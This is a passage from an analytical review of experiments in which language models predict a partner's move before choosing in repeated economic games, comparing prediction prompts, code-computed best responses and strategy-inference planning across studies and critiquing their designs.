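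The figures for Mistral Large 2 imply that it followed its own prediction in 70% to 88% of rounds. That is close to the human rate in Nyarko and Schotter's game, but Mistral's task was far easier because its partner never changed, so there was almost no reason to doubt the prediction. Participants in a game without a pure equilibrium often hold beliefs near the point where both moves are equally good, and choosing the worse move then loses them very little.

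Experimental economists have also studied whether asking people for a prediction changes how they play, and usually regard any such effect as a nuisance. Rachel Croson found in 2000 that people cooperated less in a Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game if they first had to guess what the others would do. The lower regret with SCoT in *Position*'s Prisoner's Dilemma is a change in the same direction, but joint cooperation rose slightly in Akata and colleagues' experiment with human partners.

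Elisabet Rutström and Nathaniel Wilcox found a narrower effect in 2009, using repeated matching pennies with unequal payoffs. Asking players for probabilities and paying them for accuracy changed play only in the early rounds, and only for the player whose payoffs were very unequal. Asking players which move they expected had no such effect. The SCoT question is closer to this second kind, so its large effects on some language models don't have an obvious human parallel.

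Yamin and colleagues asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations so that stating a belief could not influence the decision. SCoT depends on that influence, so an experiment on SCoT needs to compare predictions with moves and also include a condition without the prediction question.

### Passing on a whole belief

One possible fix is to give the model the probabilities in the second step instead of a single letter. This makes its task harder, because it has to calculate expected payoffs instead of comparing two numbers from the table.

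Sobotka and colleagues tested whether models act on their predictions in repeated games with two possible moves, against opponents who chose at random with fixed probabilities. They estimated each model's belief about the opponent from its internal activity and then stated that belief in the prompt. The models' choices changed a great deal, but their payoffs did not consistently improve. Stating the belief also reduced the models' bias towards the letter A. Without the stated belief, a model often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, and a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

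Two systems built for other tasks do pass on explicit beliefs, and they get better results. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a small separate model to estimate what the other party in a conversation knows or believes. In one of its games, a keeper tries to mislead a burglar into opening the wrong container. The program selects facts that the burglar probably doesn't know, and the language model uses them to write its next message.

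With GPT-4.1 nano as the keeper, the success rate rose from 52.7% without belief estimates to 73.3% with them. Li and colleagues also ran a control in which the system received random beliefs. It succeeded 59.3% of the time, so about a third of the gain didn't depend on the beliefs being accurate. All seven language models they tested in this game improved, by 5 to 21 percentage points. In a cooperative game about finding a mutual friend, GPT-4 improved from 75.0% to 82.5%, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, got slightly worse.

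In this system, the belief only limits what the language model can talk about, and the model never has to weigh payoffs by probabilities. This may be why the method works with small models.

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving SCoT a full belief. A person and a robot build a structure together, and each sees only their own drawing of how the structure should look from one side. For every drawing the person might have, a language model predicts what the person would do, compares this with what the person has done, and updates the drawing's probability. Another language model plans the robot's next move using the probabilities of all the drawings. Ordinary code then checks whether the move is physically possible, but not whether it is the best one.

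The robot needed fewer steps with this inference than without it, and participants trusted it more, but the study had only five participants. It also didn't test a robot that plans using only the most likely drawing, which would be needed to show that the distribution itself helps.

### Computing the response in code

The other fix is to have a program choose the move instead of the language model. The model estimates how likely the opponent is to make each move, and the program uses those probabilities to choose the move with the highest expected payoff. Sobotka and colleagues tested this on 1,000 games with random payoffs between 0 and 10. In about 95% of them, the program's choice had a higher expected payoff than the model's own.

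Llama 3.1 70B's own choices achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Best responding to the belief estimated from its internal activity achieved 96% of the remaining improvement. The models' own choices also did worse than best responses to the probabilities they stated in words. This result is more useful for SCoT because an experimenter can ask any model to state its probabilities. Random sampling doesn't explain the gap, which persisted when the researchers used each model's most probable move.

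However, these opponents were unusually easy to handle in code. Each chose its moves with fixed probabilities, so a program without a language model could have counted the opponent's past moves and best responded to the tally, as in fictitious play, and would probably have earned nearly as much. The model's predictions become more valuable when the opponent follows a pattern that a tally misses, or when the evidence about the opponent is in ordinary language.

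Newer models may also need less help. Sobotka and colleagues report that the gap between GPT-5.4 mini's beliefs and actions largely closed in games with two moves but returned in games with three. In three-move games, a best response to a single predicted move can also overlook a move that hedges against several possibilities, so these games are a better test of either repair.

The two repairs work best together. In the stag hunt with a 60% chance of Stag, code that receives only the prediction "Stag" still chooses wrongly, but code that receives a probability chooses correctly even if the model's estimate is almost 15 percentage points too high. With both repairs, the only remaining losses come from wrong estimates of what the opponent will do.

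It could still do worse than the model's own play if the stated belief leaves out something the model uses when it acts, as with the DeepSeek-trained model. *Position* cites related research on forecasting and planning, in which systems trained to forecast and decide together often beat those that do the two separately. Some forecasting errors matter much more than others, and a forecaster without access to the payoffs can't distinguish them. In the stag hunt, raising an estimate from 0.74 to 0.76 changes the best move, while raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 doesn't.

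Code that chooses a move based on the model's prediction also needs an objective to maximise. If that objective includes only the current round's payoff, the code will defect against tit-for-tat every time, however accurate the prediction.

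## Simulations in which both players predict and then respond

Kang ran simulations to compare SCoT, which counts only the current round's payoff, with posterior-sampling best response (PS-BR), which also counts later rounds. Both players were copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model from early 2026. They played the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the promotion game, the Samaritan's dilemma and the lemons game. The players saw each other's moves but could not communicate.

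Every run lasted at least 200 rounds. From then on, the game continued after each round with probability 0.75, which added three rounds on average. None of the cooperative patterns in these games needs a continuation probability above 0.5, so a player who looks ahead has a reason to cooperate in all of them.

Kang compared three ways of choosing a move. In direct choice, the model is asked only for its move. In SCoT, it is asked to predict its partner's move first. In PS-BR, the model names a strategy that its partner may be following, and a program works out the reply by simulating future rounds. The prompts for all three include the same rules, history and list of possible strategies.

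For each game and method, Kang ran 20 games and scored rounds 190 to 200, so each percentage below is based on 220 rounds. The first measure counts a round as a success if the two moves form an equilibrium of the single round or belong to the game's cooperative pattern. The second counts only rounds that match one particular cooperative pattern, which the prompt describes in advance.

| | Any equilibrium: direct | Any equilibrium: SCoT | Any equilibrium: PS-BR | Named pattern: direct | Named pattern: SCoT | Named pattern: PS-BR |
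|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Promotion game | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Samaritan's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.5% |
| Lemons | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### Reaching some equilibrium

SCoT's perfect scores on the first measure are consistent with the theorem that SCoT players who learn to predict each other end up in an equilibrium of the single round. But the scores are weak evidence that the prediction step helps, because direct choice did equally well in four of the five games.

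The measure is also lenient. In each game with two moves per player, two of the four combinations count, so players who chose at random would score 50%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count. In the Samaritan's dilemma, a round counts whenever the helper helps, regardless of what the recipient does, and helping is the helper's dominant move.

In the lemons game, a round counts as a success if the seller offers high quality and the buyer buys, or if the seller offers low quality and the buyer refuses. Direct choice scored 0%, so in every scored round either the buyer paid for poor goods or the seller offered good ones that the buyer refused, and one player lost a point it could easily have kept. This was still happening after almost 200 rounds.

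Asking for a prediction fixed the problem, but hiding the payoffs nearly fixed it too. When Kang repeated the experiment without the payoff table, direct choice scored 94.5% in the lemons game. The model evidently didn't need a prediction step to play this game sensibly, and something about the original prompt may have misled it.

Kang also switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning for direct choice. The paper presents SCoT as an addition to direct choice, which suggests that reasoning stayed off there too, but Kang doesn't state this. If SCoT ran with reasoning on, the reasoning could have caused the improvement in the lemons game. Either way, someone choosing a prompt for a reasoning model would want to compare the two prompts with reasoning on.

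The results don't include the models' predictions, so they can't show whether the pairs reached equilibrium by learning to predict each other, as in the theorem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two SCoT players would defect even if all their predictions were wrong.

### Following a named cooperative pattern

Kang tried to reduce each player's uncertainty about which equilibrium the other would aim for by describing one cooperative strategy in the prompt and telling each model to expect the other player to follow it. SCoT and direct choice still scored 0% in all five games.

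In four of them, a short-sighted player should do this, because following the pattern means turning down an immediate gain. The more firmly a SCoT player believes the hint, the more clearly the best response is to exploit it.

The Battle of the Sexes is different because its three cooperative patterns (always J, always F and taking turns) require no sacrifice in any round. Two SCoT players who believed the hint would each predict the right letter and choose it, scoring 100% as a pair. Short-sightedness therefore can't explain the 0% in this game.

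Kang doesn't say which of the three patterns was the target. If it was a single letter, the pairs never chose that letter together in any of the 220 scored rounds. They had coordinated perfectly on the first measure, so they may have always settled on the other letter. If the target was taking turns, a pair that always chose the same letter would still have matched it in five or six of the 11 scored rounds. To score 0% on that target, every pair would have had to choose different letters from each other in every round or take turns exactly out of step with the target.

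The models may have ignored the hint when predicting, or they may have predicted correctly and then chosen something else, as Mistral Large 2 often did in the same game. Either would be strange. An error in setting up or scoring the target would produce the same result. The printed predictions would show which of these happened and would be easy to report.

### How much help PS-BR had

PS-BR missed only one scored round in 220 in each of two games and none in the other three. But it differed from SCoT in several ways. The model identified a whole strategy, whereas a SCoT player predicts a single move. The calculation included later rounds, and the program chose the moves instead of the model.

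The program's task was easy once it had the right strategy. It simulates each strategy on its list against the partner's and picks the one that earns the most. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the named strategy punishes a defection for three rounds, so over four rounds cooperation earns 12 points and constant defection earns 5. The program will therefore choose to cooperate.

The list also narrows the choice. Grim trigger is the only strategy on the list Kang prints for the Prisoner's Dilemma that reacts to the partner's moves, though the list in the simulations may have been longer. A player who selects from such a list doesn't have to come up with the idea of conditional cooperation.

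The model had to name its partner's strategy, but the prompt had already told it which one to expect, so it could succeed by repeating that label. Since both players received this kind of hint and both programs responded by cooperating, the history of play soon confirmed the hints. Kang fairly describes the experiment as a "belief-conditioned implementation test". But Kang also takes the results as evidence that off-the-shelf agents can reach stable cooperation by inferring each other's strategies, although the agents in this experiment had little to infer.

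A harder test would give the model a false hint, or a partner who leaves the cooperative pattern halfway through. Kang says the experiments also cover matched games of fixed length and behaviour off the cooperative path, but the results tables contain neither.

Another test would be to tell the model its partner's strategy and let it choose its own moves for the rest of the game. If the model cooperated, the program's arithmetic would be unnecessary. One could also keep the program but have it count only the current round. The program would then fail in the same four games as a SCoT player that responds correctly, and should score 100% in the Battle of the Sexes. Sobotka and colleagues found that, given the same beliefs, a program usually chose better moves than the models did, so moving the choice into code could account for part of PS-BR's advantage.

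### When the payoffs are hidden

In the third experiment, Kang removed the payoff table from the prompt but still named the cooperative strategy. Players could still see their partner's moves, but after each round they received only their own payoff, with random noise added.

| | Any equilibrium: direct | Any equilibrium: SCoT | Any equilibrium: PS-BR | Named pattern: direct | Named pattern: SCoT | Named pattern: PS-BR |
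|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotion game | 100% | 70.9% | 100% | 0% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Samaritan's dilemma | 69.1% | 60.0% | 90.5% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Lemons | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

SCoT did worse than direct choice on the first measure in two games, the Samaritan's dilemma and the promotion game. With only 20 runs, the gap in the Samaritan's dilemma could easily be due to chance, but the larger gap in the promotion game is harder to attribute to chance. In the Samaritan's dilemma, the helper helped in 60.0% of rounds under SCoT, not far above the 50% expected from choosing at random.

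These results may be weak evidence of how well SCoT works with noisy payoffs, because the SCoT players may not have seen any. Kang's printed prompts for SCoT and direct choice list both players' past moves but not past payoffs. If these are the complete prompts, the model had to answer the second question by comparing the outcomes of its moves without any information about them.

The model's training data is another possible source, however. The prompts name the game, for example as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and any recent model will have been trained on many texts about that game.

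PS-BR had much more help. Its program kept nine candidate values for the payoff in each cell of the table, spaced half a standard deviation of the noise apart, with the true value in the middle. After each round, the program updated the candidates' probabilities by Bayes' rule, drew one value for each cell, and planned as if those values were correct. Qwen took no part in this. The experiment shows that a program can learn payoffs from a well-chosen list while a language model labels the opponent's strategy, but not that the model can learn the payoffs itself.

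In the Prisoner's Dilemma, PS-BR scored 100% on the first measure and 72.7% on the second. If both figures come from the same runs, the remaining rounds were all mutual defection. Some pairs had probably settled into defecting. Temporary punishments are a less likely explanation, because under the named strategy only the injured player defects during a punishment. PS-BR's five scores on the second measure lie within 7 percentage points of each other, so they give no reason to think that one game was harder than another.

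SCoT pairs cooperated in 15% of the scored rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma when they didn't know the payoffs, and in none when they did. That 15% is 33 rounds, the number that three runs of full cooperation would produce. A player who can't see what it would gain by defecting has less reason to defect, but three runs are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Two players who predict in the same way

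Pairing identical players can create its own problems. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-step prompt like SCoT on Llama 3.3 70B and varied how many steps of reasoning the prediction used.

In the simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time. Each earns 5 points if the letters differ and nothing if they match. The game lasts 15 rounds, so the best possible score is 75, and every game starts from a round in which the players matched.

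A depth-0 player makes no prediction and, in effect, picks the letter that would have worked against its partner's last move. A depth-1 player predicts what a depth-0 partner would do and chooses the other letter. A depth-2 player does the same for a depth-1 partner. When each player could see only its partner's last move, the average scores were as follows:

| | Partner at depth 0 | Partner at depth 1 | Partner at depth 2 |
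|---|---|---|---|
| Player at depth 0 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Player at depth 1 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Player at depth 2 | 0 | 75 | 0 |

Suppose both players have just chosen A. Two depth-0 players both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and so on. Two depth-1 players each expect the other to switch, so both stay with A forever. If one player is depth-0 and the other is depth-1, the depth-0 player switches, the depth-1 player stays, and they earn points in every round. Because there are only two letters, a depth-2 player makes the same choice as a depth-0 player, which explains the checkerboard.

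Mu and colleagues call two players aligned if their reasoning depths differ by one step and misaligned otherwise, so two players who reason in the same way count as misaligned. The comparison between depths 0 and 1 matters most for SCoT. Adding a prediction step to one player raised the score from 0 to 75, and adding it to the second player too brought the score back to 0.

This is consistent with the SCoT theorem, which assumes that players learn to predict each other. Here, a depth-1 player predicts wrongly 15 times in a row and never changes its method. A SCoT player normally sees the whole history and might notice its errors. When Mu and colleagues told the players how often their partner had chosen each letter, two depth-1 players still scored 0, while the other misaligned pairs averaged between 12 and 22 points.

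They also built a player that learns its partner's depth by tracking which of the three depths has best predicted the partner's moves. With a depth-1 partner, it lost one round and then scored in all the others, for 70 points. But two such players paired together scored 0. Each first assumes the other is at depth 0, so both stay. Each then concludes the other is at depth 1, so both switch. As can happen with PS-BR, neither player's list of depths contains the strategy its partner is following.

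Another version largely solved this by adding a little randomness: the player draws a depth at random, favouring depths that have predicted well. Two of these players averaged 68 points because they eventually drew different depths and stopped matching.

The same pattern appeared in three harder tasks. In one, two agents had to pass each other on a small grid without getting in each other's way. Aligned pairs needed about 6 steps, and misaligned pairs needed between 23 and 30, the limit. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, aligned pairs averaged 44 to 51 steps to deliver a soup, and misaligned pairs averaged 84 to 100.

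The effect shrank when Mu and colleagues added a third letter and raised the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9. Two depth-1 players who saw only the last move then averaged 54 points, and one aligned pair did worse. With three letters, two of them work against any given move, so a wrong prediction often does no harm. Since they changed the number of letters and the temperature together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

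### More reasoning without a prediction step

Other experiments let models reason more without asking them to predict anyone's move. They are indirectly relevant to SCoT because SCoT's second prompt also makes the model work through its options before choosing.

Li and Shirado (2025) began *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* with a public goods game for four players. Each player either keeps its points or contributes them to a common pot, which the game doubles and divides equally among all four. A player gets back only half a point for each point it contributes, so keeping them is the dominant choice, although all four double their points if everyone contributes.

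GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-round games when it answered directly. When it first worked through a chain of 15 reasoning steps, it contributed in 33, and five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking GPT-4o to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by a similar amount. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, which makes the drop less surprising.

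Li and Shirado then compared standard models with reasoning models from the same companies. The reasoning models from all three companies cooperated less, usually by a wide margin. Affonso (2026) got different results in a larger study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models in 38 games. The prompts follow Akata and colleagues' format for direct choice, which doesn't ask for a prediction. Three of the models have a counterpart that reasons first.

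| Study | Games | Models | Cooperation, standard | Cooperation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | GPT-4o and o1 | 95% | 16% |
| Li and Shirado | Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% | 3% |
| Li and Shirado | Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3% | 0% |
| Affonso | Ten cooperation games, repeated | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off and on | 39.8% | 39.3% |
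| Affonso | Ten cooperation games, repeated | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| Affonso | Ten cooperation games, repeated | DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The number of rounds probably explains some of the disagreement, since a player who reasons about its own points can find a reason to cooperate in a repeated game but not in a single round. The pairs of models compared also differ. GPT-4o and o1 were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap between them. Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 with thinking on and off isolates the effect of reasoning much better, and there the difference was half a percentage point.

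Affonso's lowest cooperation rates, 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, are harder to interpret. The study lists both as standard models, but GPT-5 models normally reason before they answer. If these two did so here, the study contains more evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation than its three pairs alone provide.

The study also gives a reason not to generalise from Qwen 3.5-27B's 0% under direct choice. Qwen 3.5 Flash, from the same family, cooperated in 49.4% of rounds without a prediction question or a planning program. It cooperated 71% of the time after its partner cooperated and 7% after its partner defected. Claude Opus 4.6 came even closer to tit-for-tat, at 93% and 5%. Most of these games lasted ten rounds and the opponents varied, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Kang's. Still, many models cooperate conditionally without being prompted to predict or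 plan.

### Players that differ from each other

Kang's theory is meant for markets where agents from different companies interact, but in the simulations both players always used the same model and the same method. Two copies of a model have the same tendencies, and with PS-BR they also use the same list of strategies, so each can recognise what the other is doing.

Sixteen of the models in Affonso's study played each other as well as themselves. Most cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, and often less. PS-BR's near-perfect scores may therefore be close to the best it can do. The study doesn't show how its newest and most capable models would play against each other, because they faced only scripted opponents.

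Li and Shirado also mixed models in groups of four that played the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. GPT-4o then contributed less over the rounds. In groups with two of each model, the share of players contributing fell from 57.5% to below 50%, even though o1 had started to contribute more.

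A similar experiment could pair a SCoT player with a direct-choice player or a PS-BR player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a SCoT player paired with a PS-BR player should defect and earn 5 points in the first round, then face retaliation. In coordination games, a mixed pair might do better than two SCoT players, as happened for Mu and colleagues, whose agents succeeded when only one of the two tried to predict the other.
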